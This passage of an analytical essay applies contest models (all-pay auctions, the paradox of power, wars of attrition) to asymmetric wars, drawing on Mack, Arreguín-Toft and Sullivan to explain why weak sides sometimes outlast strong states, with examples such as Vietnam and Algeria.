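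Spending caps hurt much more in a decisive contest. *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) solves the all-pay auction for two players with different budgets and stakes. Under its solution, the laggard in the worked example, with a budget of 20, stays out 14 times in 15. With a stake of 300, it wins about once in 450 contests. The leader can beat the laggard's largest possible effort by spending 6.7, and it spends that much 93 per cent of the time.

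Raising the laggard's stake to 600 lowers its chance of winning to about 1 in 900. The higher stake gives the laggard more reason to gamble on the leader making a small effort, so in equilibrium the leader makes its full effort more often.

Even a generous spending cap can greatly reduce the laggard's chance of winning. With a stake of 600 and no cap, the laggard wins 75 per cent of the time. With a cap of 299, it wins 25 per cent of the time, even though it would never spend more than 300 without one. The leader is willing to spend up to 100, which counts as 300 after adjusting for its ability, so it can always go slightly above a laggard that has to stop at 299. Real contests are never decided this precisely, and a little luck would make the drop less abrupt. But a budget slightly larger than the rival's is more valuable when small differences in effort decide who wins.

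Stakes can stop mattering if both sides are short of money. Liu and colleagues show that if two players have the same budget, and it is less than half of the smaller stake, both spend everything they have. If two equally able players have budgets of 40 each and stakes of 100 and 600, each has an even chance of winning. Liu and colleagues cite large language model development as an example of competition under tight budgets, since firms have to divide limited resources among computing power, data and staff.

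A government's budget depends partly on its stake. A state that fears conquest can raise taxes, conscript soldiers, borrow and ask its allies for help, which it might refuse to do for a lesser cause. The cap in these models is best thought of as the limit that remains after the state has tried all of these measures. The cap will be much tighter for a state facing a sudden invasion, because taxes and loans take time.

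### The paradox of power

Poor contestants may fight hard even when they have no more at stake than rich ones. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) describes how poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones, although one might expect the strong to grow stronger. Hirshleifer attributes this to what each side gives up to fight.

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer distinguishes two ways of making a living. People can produce things, or they can take what others have produced and defend what they have. In his model, each side divides its resources between the two. Heley (2022) writes out the equations in a restatement also titled *The Paradox of Power*. Everything both sides produce goes into a common pool, which they divide according to the resources each puts into fighting, using the same formula as the lottery contest.

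In the simplest version, the pool is the sum of what the two sides produce. If a poor side has resources of 100, a rich side has 200 and r is 1, then in equilibrium each spends 75 on fighting, which is three quarters of the poor side's resources and three eighths of the rich side's. They produce 25 and 125, so the pool is 150 and each gets 75, although the rich side started with twice as much. Both would have had more if neither had fought.

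This happens because moving one unit of resources from production to fighting shrinks the pool by one unit, and each side loses only its share of that unit. A side that gets a third of the pool loses a third of a unit, half as much as a side that gets two thirds. The side with the smaller share therefore has more reason to keep moving resources into fighting, and it does so until the two shares are equal or it has nothing left to move.

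If the two sides' output is complementary, as it might be between countries that trade a lot, the rich side spends more on fighting than the poor one. The poor side still improves its relative position when decisiveness is low, but does not catch up completely.

The paradox disappears if the contest is decisive enough. Suppose the rich side has 900 and the poor side has 100. If r is 1, the poor side spends everything on fighting and gets 32 per cent of the pool, although it started with only 10 per cent of the resources. If r is 4, it still spends everything but gets only 7 per cent, and would have been better off if neither side had fought. Its share falls below 10 per cent when r is above about 3. As r rises, the rich side's larger effort counts for more, and the poor side cannot respond because it has already spent all it has. Hirshleifer also concludes that the richer side improves its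 relative position only when decisiveness is high enough.

The paradox of power and higher stakes are competing explanations for why poor countries fight hard. Both predict that a poor side will devote a larger share of its resources to a contest. But in Hirshleifer's model, the poor side never spends more in absolute terms than an equally able rich side. So if a laggard outspends the leader, a higher stake can explain it but the paradox of power can't.

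The two explanations also differ on what happens when the poor side gets richer. In the first example, if the poor side's resources rise from 100 to 150, the share it spends on fighting falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If it had been fighting hard because of a high stake, extra wealth would give it no reason to fight less hard and might let it spend more. This difference could be tested, though it would be hard to do so with real states, because growing richer often changes what a country has to lose.

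Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 participants. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, report that these experiments supported the paradox of power.

Durham and colleagues also tested whether people would fight as much as the model predicts or cooperate to produce a larger total income. Their behaviour was much closer to the model's prediction, but they cooperated somewhat more than it predicts. They cooperated more when they faced the same partner in every round, and more in the sixteenth round than on average. Durham and colleagues interpret this as people learning to cooperate. States usually face the same rivals for decades, as the fixed pairs did, so the model may overstate how much they would fight.

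Wealth may also reduce effort by making the prize seem less valuable. Baik and colleagues ran lottery contests at the University of East Anglia in which groups of three students competed for a prize of 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds. Each student had a budget of 90, 180 or 540 tokens per round, depending on the session. A player who cares only about the average payoff should bid 40 with any of these budgets, since even the smallest is more than enough to cover that bid. Average bids were 46 with the low budget, 70 with the medium one and 46 with the high one.

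In other sessions, players had the medium budget plus a fixed payment they could not bid. They bid less than players with the medium budget alone, and about as much as those with the high budget. Baik and colleagues conclude that richer players care less about winning the same prize, so in effect wealth lowers their stake.

This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the difference between the medium and high budgets was worth £10.80, which is unlikely to change how much a student values money unless they think about their laboratory winnings separately from the rest of their wealth. It also does not explain why bids rose between the low and medium budgets, when players were getting richer too. Baik and colleagues suggest that having more money makes spending it feel less costly, and that this effect dominates at low budgets. Everyone in a session had the same budget, so the experiment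 did not test how a poor player behaves against a rich one.

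## Outlasting a stronger opponent

In a war of attrition, each side decides how long to carry on, rather than how much effort to make as in the contests so far. Both sides incur losses every month the contest lasts, and the one that stays longer wins the prize. Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to analyse animals that settle disputes by display instead of fighting. Economists have since applied it to strikes, price wars and lobbying.

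### Stake divided by cost

The most months a side would willingly fight equals its stake divided by its monthly losses. Suppose a small state has a stake of 100 and loses 10 a month, while a large state has a stake of 10 and loses 0.5 a month. The small state would fight for up to 10 months and the large one for up to 20, so the large state wins, although it has only a tenth as much at stake. If the small state's stake rises to 300, its limit becomes 30 months and it wins.

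As in the lottery contest, a higher stake offsets a higher cost one for one. Ability matters because an army that fights better inflicts heavier losses on its enemy, which shortens the time the enemy will hold out. In the first example, the small state could match the large state by doubling the large state's losses from 0.5 to 1 a month.

The Irish Republican Army's manual, quoted by the game theorist Asako, describes a plan for a war of attrition that would cause so many casualties that the enemy's public would demand withdrawal. In a nuclear crisis, the main drawback of holding out is the risk of disaster.

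At a cost of 10 a month, a stake of 300 justifies up to 30 months of fighting, but the state can fight that long only if it can raise 300. If it can raise only 120, it has to stop after 12 months and the large state wins. Levin (2004) points out in the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* that a player who is sure to run out of resources on a known date would do better to quit at the start than to pay for a contest it will lose.

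Without such a date, it is less clear when a side will quit. After five months, the small state in the first example has lost 50, which it can't get back. The prize is still worth 100 and a month still costs 10, so the state should be as willing to fight for ten more months as it was at the start. Whether it should carry on depends on how soon it expects the large state to quit, and the large state faces the same problem.

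### Who should give way

Hammerstein and Parker (1981) gave biology's standard answer in *The asymmetric war of attrition*. The side with the higher ratio of stake to cost persists and the other retreats at once, so there is no long fight. This requires each side to know which of them has the higher ratio, but not the exact figures.

The opposite convention can also hold. If the large state expects the small one to stay for more than 20 months, it will retreat immediately, and the small state will never have to stay that long. Maynard Smith and Parker called this kind of outcome paradoxical. They showed that it can be stable among animals, but that a population that initially ignored differences in stakes would evolve towards the common-sense convention.

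Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, explain why the paradoxical convention is fragile. If animals sometimes fight by mistake when they should retreat, an animal that relies on a threat to stay occasionally has to carry it out, and natural selection weeds out threats that cost too much. The small state would have to be ready to fight for 20 months, at a cost of 200, for a prize worth 100, while the large state would have to be ready for only 10 months, at a cost of 5, for a prize worth 10. If mistakes happen, but rarely, the only stable rule is that the contestant with the higher ratio persists.

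A similar argument applies to governments, although they do not evolve. It is hard to believe a government that threatens to spend more than the prize is worth, and an opponent who doubts the threat may test it.

### A perverse equilibrium

In another equilibrium, both sides fight and each gives up at a random time. The small state loses 10 by fighting for another month and wins 100 if the large state quits in that month, so it breaks even if the large state's chance of quitting is 10/100, or 10 per cent a month. The large state loses 0.5 by fighting for another month and wins 10 if the small state quits, so it breaks even if the small state's chance of quitting is 5 per cent a month.

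Neither side can do better by changing its plan when each quits at the rate that makes the other break even. That rate is the other side's cost divided by the other side's stake. The large state quits at twice the rate of the small one, so it is the first to quit two thirds of the time. The war lasts 6.7 months on average, and neither side expects a net gain, because its expected costs equal its expected winnings.

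A higher stake now makes the small state less likely to win. If its stake rises to 300, it still quits at a rate of 5 per cent a month, because that rate depends only on the large state's cost and stake. But the large state's rate falls to 3.3 per cent, because the small state, with more to gain, breaks even with a smaller chance of victory each month. The small state's chance of winning falls from 67 to 40 per cent.

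Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, reports that the game theorists Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found this result troubling and suggested that the weaker player should concede immediately. There is good reason to doubt that real states randomise in this way. The large state does equally well by staying or leaving, so it has no motive of its own to quit at 10 per cent a month rather than 5 or 20. In the model it quits at 10 per cent only because that rate keeps the small state willing to randomise.

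### When stakes are private

Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, dropped the assumption that everyone knows who has more to gain. In their model, each contestant knows its own stake but only the probabilities of its opponent's possible stakes. The contestants belong to two visibly different classes, such as old and young birds.

They proved that there is a continuum of equilibria, even when the two classes are alike in everything that affects the contest. For example, suppose every bird's stake is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, the bird with the higher stake always wins. In another, an old bird with a stake of 0.5 gives up at the same moment as a young bird with a stake of 0.1, and old birds win 18 per cent of the time. In a third, an old bird with a stake of 0.5 gives up at the same moment as a young bird with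 a stake of 0.01, and old birds win 4 per cent of the time.

The old birds give up quickly because they expect the young ones to hold on, and the young ones hold on because they expect the old ones to give up. Nalebuff and Riley use this to explain pecking orders based on visible traits. They add that such orders would not be absolute, because a low-ranking animal with a great deal at stake will occasionally mount a serious challenge.

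If states behave like this, a country might yield to its neighbour because it always has, and an outsider who compared their stakes would predict the wrong winner.

### Choosing between the equilibria

Theorists have tried to narrow these possibilities by making small changes to the model and checking which equilibria survive. One change is to give each side a small chance of being the kind that never quits. Such a side might be irrational, or its leaders might expect to be killed if they conceded.

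Levin works through this version, in which both stakes are known. The longer a side holds on, the more likely it is to be the kind that never quits, and an ordinary side quits once it is sure that its opponent is of that kind. In equilibrium, both sides must become sure at the same time. Suppose each side in the first example has a 1 per cent chance of being the kind that never quits. If they quit only at the rates in the perverse equilibrium, it would take 46 months to be sure about the large state and 92 to be sure about the small one. The two times match only if the small state gives up at the start nine times in ten.

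The table gives the small state's chance of winning under each account.

| Small state's stake | Small state's limit | If the higher ratio persists | In the perverse equilibrium | If each side has a 1% chance of never quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 0% | 67% | 7% |
| 300 | 30 months | 100% | 40% | 87% |

So a small doubt about whether each side will ever quit is enough to make a higher stake an advantage again, but the result depends heavily on how large that doubt is for each side. Suppose the small state's stake is 100 and its chance of never quitting is 10 per cent, while the large state's chance of never quitting is still 1 per cent. Then neither gives up at the start, and the small state wins two times in three. If the small state's chance of never quitting is 20 per cent instead, the large state gives up immediately three times in four.

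A reputation for fanaticism can therefore have the same effect as a higher stake. Nobody can measure whether the chance that a government will never quit is 1 per cent or 10, so the model is more useful for explaining how a war's outcome might depend on beliefs about that chance than for predicting who will win.

Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, instead let the payoffs from staying vary randomly over time and let the two sides receive different payoffs from leaving. Only equilibria without deliberate randomising remain, which rules out the perverse one. But in the simple model, either side could retreat in an equilibrium without randomising, so this result alone does not guarantee that the side with the higher ratio wins.

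Myatt returns to private stakes with a model in which each side knows its own limit and how likely each possible limit is for the other. He adds a distant deadline, after which a coin toss awards the prize. A side with a very high stake will stay until the deadline, because an even chance of the prize is worth the wait. The side more likely to have such a stake can make the more believable threat to hold out. Working backwards from the deadline leaves one equilibrium. As the deadline moves further away, the side that appears weaker comes to give up at once, even if its real limit is longer than its opponent's.

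A state appears stronger mostly by being more likely to have an extremely long limit on how long it will fight. Suppose both sides know that the small state's limit is about 12 months with a standard deviation of 2, and the large state's is about 10 months with a standard deviation of 4. If both limits follow a bell curve, the small state's is longer about two thirds of the time. But the large state's is about 200 times as likely to exceed 20 months, so the small state gives up.

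In *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, Myatt (2025) writes that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make it stronger. A state with a large, well-known stake could lose to one whose motives are unclear. Myatt also notes that players may have reason to make others think they value the prize highly, whether or not they do.

The weaker-looking side gives up instantly only in the limit, as the deadline becomes infinitely distant. With a finite deadline, it gives up quickly, and sides that look closely matched will still fight. The model also assumes that a side knows how it looks to its opponent. In Vietnam, the communist forces fought on although American strategists expected them to break. Either the communists did not accept that estimate of themselves, or the model leaves out something important about such wars.

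### Why unequal wars go on

Myatt concludes that the war of attrition cannot by itself explain why contestants delay before conceding. If both know which of them appears weaker, that one should concede on the first day.

Two sides may have to fight to find out which is stronger. Parker and Rubenstein also analysed contests in which animals can learn about each other only by competing. They found that natural selection favours short contests when costs are high relative to the prize, when each round reveals a lot about fighting ability, and when one animal is a much better fighter. By the same reasoning, a long war would be more likely when each battle reveals little about either side's strength, as might happen when guerrillas avoid large engagements.

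Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, argue that the standard model poorly describes wars such as those in Vietnam and Algeria. One side was fighting for its existence against an opponent that would survive defeat. The sides could also vary how hard they fought, whereas in the standard model they can only stay or leave. Even a small side can fight very hard for a short time, which may persuade the larger one to leave. Agastya and McAfee also doubt that a fixed budget describes the smaller side well, since in Vietnam and Algeria it "somehow kept fighting".

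Their model resembles a tug of war. The side that makes the greater effort in a battle moves the front one step towards the other's end, and the war finishes when the front reaches either end. Defeat is worse than stalemate, and both sides care less about the future than the present. A losing side therefore has a reason to fight even if it will probably lose in the end, because each battle it wins postpones defeat.

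For example, suppose a side would lose 100 if defeated and discounts losses by 10 per cent per period. As the underdog, it will spend up to 17 on a battle when it is one battle from defeat, and up to 14 when it is three battles from defeat. But its chance of winning a battle falls as it gets closer to defeat. The model also allows a draw, in which the front settles somewhere in the middle and neither side thinks it worth fighting on.

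This explains why a weak side with a great deal to lose would keep fighting, but it doesn't show that its high stake lets it win.

### Evidence from animals and people

Animals fit the war of attrition less well than its origins might suggest. Parker and Thompson (1980), in *Dung Fly Struggles*, tested the model against real contests between flies. Because a contest ends when the less persistent fly gives up, they could not see how long the winner would have stayed, so they calculated how long contests should last if the model were right. The fit was superficially good but failed on closer analysis, and the flies seemed to settle their contests by assessing each other.

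*What Determines the Duration of War* (Briffa, 2014) describes how biologists try to tell whether the loser of a contest persists to its own limit or assesses its opponent. If the loser fights to its own limit, contests should last longer when the loser is stronger, and the winner's strength should matter less. If the loser compares itself with its opponent, contests should also be shorter when the winner is stronger. But a stronger winner could also shorten a fight by injuring the loser faster, so shorter fights against stronger winners do not prove that the loser was comparing.

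The results vary by species. Killifish, house crickets and fallow deer appear to use different methods at different stages of a fight, and attacking and defending hermit crabs use different information. Hammerstein and Parker's rule, which depends on each side comparing itself with the other, probably describes some of these contests better than others.

People seem to expect both strength and stakes to affect who wins a conflict. In *Not by strength alone* (2015), children aged six to eight predicted the winners of conflicts between others. The contestants differed in size, strength, allies, hunger and whether they owned the disputed object. The children's predictions followed the logic of the asymmetric war of attrition, even when these cues conflicted. Their answers followed a different pattern when they were asked how hard the characters would search for something, so they were not just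 assuming that hungrier people try harder at everything.

This evidence shows what children expect, and their shared intuition could be wrong. A study of adults looked at behaviour. According to PsyPost's *Being big and strong counts for little in non-physical conflicts*, players in a waiting game began with 225 units, lost one for each second they stayed, and earned 100 for outlasting their opponent. They saw stronger opponents as more inclined to aggression, but an opponent's apparent strength had no significant correlation with how they played. This was sensible, since strength does not help anyone wait. Unlike in a true war of attrition, players learned the result only after withdrawing, so a winner kept losing units after the opponent had left, as in an all-pay auction.

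### Evidence from wars

Briffa applied the biologists' test to 44 wars between pairs of states from 1823 to 2003, leaving out stalemates and wars between coalitions. He measured power by population, urban population, military personnel, energy use and a combined index. On every measure, the more powerful side was more likely to win. Wars tended to last longer when either side was more powerful, and the winner's power was more strongly linked to duration than the loser's.

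He therefore found no sign that losers decided when to give up by comparing their own power with the winner's. He suggests that losers fight to their limits and that winners sometimes fight longer than they need to, perhaps to discourage future wars. Another possible explanation is that powerful states fight longer wars because the prizes are larger or the fighting is further from home.

A sample of wars is also poorly suited to testing Hammerstein and Parker's rule, because it leaves out any dispute in which the weaker side knows that it is weaker and concedes on the first day. The 44 wars may mostly be ones in which the two sides disagreed about who would last longer.

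Briffa's measures do not capture stakes. He suggests that a state fighting for its survival might overcome a difference in power, as an animal can when it values a resource very highly, but he did not test this. The closest evidence he cites is by Langlois and Langlois, who treated the size of a state's military relative to its population as a sign of how much the state was willing to bear. Their results suggest that this influenced the other side's decision to give up. But the paradox of power could also lead a state to build a relatively large military without a higher stake, so having a large one is weak evidence that the state has more to lose.

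## Why strong states lose small wars

The more powerful side was more likely to win the wars that Briffa studied, but there are well-known exceptions. France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000 men, then lost it in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000 troops there. The United States later sent more than 500,000 troops to Vietnam and also had to leave. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) adds Algeria, Indonesia, Cyprus, Aden, Morocco and Tunisia, where local nationalists also achieved their aims against industrial powers with far better arms.

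Mack found it fairly easy to explain why the guerrillas survived. They refused to fight on their enemy's terms and hid among the population or in forests and mountains. He was more interested in why enemies whose armies were undefeated went home. His answer was that the war mattered much more to the weaker side, and he thought this followed from the difference in strength itself.

### A limited war against a total one

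The guerrillas could not invade the great power they were fighting, so if it lost an army abroad it could send another. It would stop only when its leaders or its public no longer wanted to go on. The French force that the Vietnamese destroyed at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was only 3 per cent of the French troops in Indochina, but France gave up the war. The United States had less than 0.3 per cent of its population in Vietnam at the peak of its own war there.

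Mack calls these wars "total" for the weaker side because the enemy's army was already in its country. Occupation gives groups that agree on little else a common enemy, and a resistance movement can demand sacrifices that a peacetime government could not. For the great power, the wars were "limited". It expected to win easily without full mobilisation, which it could not justify anyway because its survival was not at risk.

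Mack argues that each side's stake depends on its relative strength. The wider the gap in strength, the less a great power has to fear from losing and the more its opponent does. If he is right, differences in strength tend to produce differences in stakes that partly offset them, and unequal wars will be closer than the number of soldiers on each side would imply.

Occupation does not always lead to resistance, though. Mack notes that most people in occupied Europe during the Second World War thought surrender was better than resistance, at least until the Nazis began to lose. In Malaya, the Chinese insurgents and the Malays were too deeply divided to form a common front. People are unlikely to fight an occupier unless they think fighting could work, so having a lot at stake does not guarantee a determined defence.

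### How delay leads to withdrawal

A great power's weak commitment to a war is not tested if it wins quickly. Most colonial wars of the late nineteenth century were won quickly and met little opposition at home. Mack points to two exceptions, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916 to 1922, which were long and bitter and divided the British public.

When a limited war drags on, its supporters have to compete with other groups for public money. The government may have to raise taxes or introduce conscription, and the people affected will ask why. Soldiers also question the war, and Mack describes mutinies, desertion and drug addiction among American troops in the last years in Vietnam. Moral objections carry more weight when the nation is not in danger. The British public showed no outrage at the bombing of German cities, while the bombing of Vietnam caused widespread protest.

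These quarrels are themselves a burden of the war, because they use up time and goodwill that leaders need for other things. Mack thinks governments leave because the war's opponents at home have become too strong to resist, not because the governments come to see the war as wrong.

The army has no good way to prevent this. If it spreads out to hold territory, the guerrillas can attack its small detachments, and if it concentrates, it leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops would help but increase opposition at home, while withdrawing some would calm the public but make the army's problem worse.

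Even a military victory may not help the stronger side. French troops destroyed the Algerian independence movement's network in the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but their use of torture helped turn people in France against the war, and France left in 1962. In 1968, communist forces suffered heavy losses in the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam. Afterwards the American government refused its generals' request for 200,000 more men, the first such request it had turned down, and President Johnson decided not to stand for re-election.

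Yearly figures give a rough check on how much the casualties mattered. *Selected Statistics on the Vietnam War, With a Few from Iraq* gives 14,592 American deaths from enemy action in 1968 and 1,380 in 1971, or about 29 and fewer than 6 for every thousand American troops in Vietnam. The war had become much less deadly even for the troops who remained, but the United States kept withdrawing, reducing its force from 539,000 in mid-1969 to 24,000 at the end of 1972.

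The rate of loss alone therefore does not explain why the United States decided to leave. Mack also stresses that the public could see no end to the war, which fits the later years better. Even smaller yearly losses are not worth accepting if they achieve nothing. This is also why, in Henry Kissinger's phrase, the guerrilla "wins if he does not lose".

### Strong states that stayed

The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Neither country could have invaded the Soviet Union, so by Mack's argument we would expect a half-hearted effort. He explains that Czechoslovakia mattered to the Soviet Union because it formed a corridor from western Europe to the Soviet border, and because its ideas about national independence might have spread to the other satellite states and eventually to the Soviet Union itself.

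This is sensible, but it weakens the theory. If a small neighbour can threaten a great power's vital interests without being able to attack it, an outsider can't infer the great power's stake from the difference in strength and has to look at what the great power stands to lose.

Mack also considered whether democracies are more easily worn down. The great powers that conceded in Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Palestine and Indonesia were all democracies, whereas the Soviet government did not tolerate protest. He thought dictatorships have the same disputes over resources but mostly confine them to the ruling elite. His example was Portugal, a dictatorship that was still fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau while part of its elite wanted closer ties with the European Community instead.

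A coup in Lisbon in the spring of 1974 soon supported Mack's argument. A note added to *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* records that the new government dropped the claim that the colonies were part of Portugal. The Soviet Union also left Afghanistan in 1989 without winning. Repression may let a great power fight for longer, but Portugal and the Soviet Union both had to withdraw.

Mack expected settlers to fight harder than the countries they came from, because they would lose their whole position if the local population took power. Algeria's settlers did turn to terrorism against the French state. In Mozambique, however, talk of a breakaway settler state faded as large numbers of whites moved to Portugal and South Africa. Because these settlers had somewhere else to go, they had less at stake than Mack supposed.

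### How much punishment a side will take

*War power and the willingness to suffer*, by the political scientist Steven Rosen (1972), treats the willingness to suffer losses as something that can offset inferior power. If a strong army kills ten enemy soldiers for each one it loses, the weaker side can still outlast it if it will accept more than ten times as many deaths.

Mack makes this willingness depend on whether survival is at stake, but Mueller doubted that the communists in Vietnam were fighting to survive. They already had a state in the North and could have kept it by leaving the South alone.

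Mueller's claim that communist losses were almost unprecedented relies on uncertain estimates. According to *The War in Numbers* (2025), a chapter in a history of the war, most of the available statistics come from the American government. Its figures for its own troops and casualties are relatively accurate, but most of the others are problematic. If the government overcounted the enemy's dead, communist losses were less exceptional than Mueller believed.

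Part of the explanation may be that the communists expected to win. Mack writes that guerrilla leaders worked hard to convince their followers that victory was certain in the end, and saw this belief as the key to the followers' willingness to accept losses. Confidence can make up for a smaller stake, because a goal worth 50 justifies as much sacrifice when victory is certain as a goal worth 100 when the odds are even.

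American bombing may also have increased North Vietnam's resolve. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) attributes that resolve to nationalism and a desire for revenge for the bombing. It cites the journalist Stanley Karnow, who wrote that the raids led many people who may have disliked communist rule to join the resistance. If so, the United States was raising its opponent's stake while trying to find its breaking point. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that reaching that point would have meant something close to genocide.

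### Strong states with a lot at stake

Arreguín-Toft objects that relative strength is a poor guide to what a state thinks it has at stake. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics because it believed its empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape, and the Cape on control of the land behind it. The United States similarly came to see South Vietnam as a test of its credibility as leader of the free world. Either country may have been wrong, but a state's effort depends on what it believes is at stake.

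He also disputes Mack's explanation of why the Americans held back. He thinks they limited the war because they feared that China would intervene and start a third world war, not because they cared little about South Vietnam. If he is right, the United States had a large stake but could use only part of its strength, much like a contestant with a spending cap.

This leaves open whose stake counts. American leaders thought that vital interests were involved, but the public eventually stopped agreeing. Mack had already written that what matters in the long run is what people who oppose the war believe is at stake and how much political influence they have. A great power's stake can therefore differ between its leaders and its public, and it can fall during a war even if its leaders' aims don't change.

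Arreguín-Toft also objects that Mack does not explain why some unequal wars end in weeks while others last for decades. He adds that if the difference in strength determines how much each side cares, weak sides should have won equally often in every period, as long as that difference stayed the same, but they have won more and more often.

The change over time is a good objection to the claim that weakness creates resolve, but resolve may still matter. Nationalism spread during the twentieth century, and people who want a state of their own may accept more losses than their grandparents did for a local ruler. Weak sides could then have become more determined without becoming weaker. Arreguín-Toft's later book, also titled *How the Weak Win Wars*, lists nationalism among the rival explanations, along with the spread of modern weapons and the decline of authoritarian great powers.

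### When the two sides fight differently

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation depends on strategy. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its ability to fight, while an indirect one attacks its will. Guerrilla warfare and barbarism, his term for bombing cities or terrorising civilians, are both indirect.

When both sides fight directly, the weak side has no protection from the strong side's advantage and loses quickly. When the weak side answers a direct attack with guerrilla warfare, it avoids the battles it would lose. The war then lasts longer than the strong side's public was led to expect, and the political pressure that Mack describes starts to build. A strong side that bombs a conventionally defended country also tends to lose, because such campaigns take time and usually make the target more determined.

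Arreguín-Toft expects strong sides to win when they use barbarism against guerrillas, because it destroys the shelter and civilian support that guerrillas need. In the Murid War of 1830 to 1859, ambushes in the forests of Chechnya badly hurt Russian columns. The Russians cut the forests down, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds. Arreguín-Toft thinks this kind of victory is self-defeating if the aim is long-term political control, as in Algeria.

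He tested the theory on wars between 1800 and 1998 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He scored each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the strong side's score because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the strong side's score was still at least five times the weak side's.

Weak sides won nearly 30 per cent of these wars. The strong side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63 per cent of the time when their approaches differed. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the approaches matched and 4.9 years when they differed, which fits his claim that differing approaches cause delay. Foreign help for the weak side, short of sending troops, does not seem to explain the pattern, because even without such help weak sides were three times as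 likely to win when the approaches differed.

### How much strategy explains

The two sides' approaches differed in only 22 of the wars in his appendix, and the weak side won 14 of those. Weak sides won about 50 of the wars for which he recorded both sides' strategies, so more than two thirds of their victories came in wars that his theory predicts they would lose.

Those victories include some of the best known. The appendix lists the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as wars in which both sides used the same approach. For Vietnam this may be a mistake, because he says in a footnote that he classified it the other way. Algeria is a clearer exception to his theory. French brutality defeated the guerrillas in Algiers, as he would predict, but France still lost because its public turned against the war, which fits Mack's theory.

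Strategy also explains little of the change over time. The table compares how often weak sides won, according to Arreguín-Toft's book, with the rate expected if only the mix of strategies had changed. The last column assumes that in every period weak sides win 24 per cent of the wars in which both sides use the same approach and 63 per cent of the others.

| Period | Wars in which approaches differed | Weak side won | Expected from strategy alone |
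|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| 1850–1899 | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| 1900–1949 | 16% | 35% | 30% |
| 1950–1999 | 22% | 51% | 33% |

The change in strategies alone would have raised the weak side's success rate by about 6 percentage points, but the actual rise was 39 points. Weak sides also did better in wars where both sides fought in the same way, winning 2 of the 30 that began before 1850 and 12 of the 30 that began in 1950 or later. Something else must have changed, perhaps weapons, nationalism, the great powers' willingness to maintain their empires or the kinds of wars that states fought.

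Part of the rise may come from how Arreguín-Toft counted. He records a stalemate as a defeat for the strong side, which probably explains why the Korean War is on the list of weak victories. His measure of strength also leaves out the quality of weapons and training. By this measure, the weak side won the Second Opium War, so China must have counted as the strong side against Britain and France. Israel counts as the weak side in the Six-Day War, as does Japan in its victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

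In those wars, the side with fewer people and soldiers often had the better army, or at least one much better than its size would suggest. These wars are evidence that population is a poor measure of ability, but not that a less able side can win by caring more. The true success rate of less able sides could therefore be well below 30 per cent.

Resolve may also work through the choice of strategy. Guerrilla warfare leaves farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands, so a population has to be very determined to choose it. After its army's defeat at Sedan in 1870, France had the terrain and popular support for a guerrilla war and considered fighting one, but surrendered when it faced the loss of Paris. Boer commanders were closely divided on the same question in 1900 and chose to fight on, partly because they trusted the British to treat civilians decently. But the British put Boer families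 in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

### Two kinds of war aim

Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) starts from the strong side's aims. The strong side can achieve what Sullivan calls brute-force aims, such as seizing a province or driving an army out of one, without the opponent's consent. Other aims are compliance-dependent, meaning that the strong side succeeds only if the opponent changes its behaviour, for example by ending its support for a rebellion.

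In a war with a brute-force aim, military strength largely decides the outcome, and the strong state can estimate it fairly well in advance. When the aim is compliance-dependent, the outcome depends much more on how much punishment the opponent will accept, which is harder to estimate. A strong state will therefore misjudge what victory requires more often in wars of this second kind, and will more often end up in one that is not worth winning.

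A simple example shows how this could happen without anybody being foolish. Suppose a great power has a stake of 100. If it wants to seize a port and can see the cost in advance, it attacks and wins when the cost is 50 and stays at home when the cost is 150, so it never loses. Now suppose it wants a government to change a policy. There is an even chance that the government will give in after a war that costs the great power 20, and an even chance that it will hold out until the cost reaches 150. It is sensible to spend 20 to find out, since an even chance of gaining 100 is worth 50. If the government does not give in, it is also sensible to stop, so the great power loses half of these wars.

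Sullivan tested her theory on 122 military interventions by major powers since 1945. In her model, the predicted success rate is more than 75 per cent for aims that can be achieved by brute force and about 20 per cent for aims that depend on the adversary's compliance. She found no clear effect of relative capabilities or strategy, which counts against both a simple balance-of-power explanation and Arreguín-Toft's theory.

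Vietnam fits her theory well. McNamara said in 1966 that the United States did not aim to destroy or overthrow North Vietnam's government, only to stop the insurrection it directed in the South. The Rolling Thunder bombing campaign was meant to hurt the North until it gave up, but the North held out. American troops won most of the large battles. Arreguín-Toft thinks they had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but its leaders reduced the fighting and waited for American opinion to force a withdrawal.

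The two kinds of aim can be hard to separate in a long war. In 2001, American-led forces overthrew the Taliban government in Afghanistan within about two months. They then tried for almost twenty years to secure its successor, which depended on Afghans accepting it, and failed. Whether the intervention counts as a success therefore depends on which aim it is judged by.

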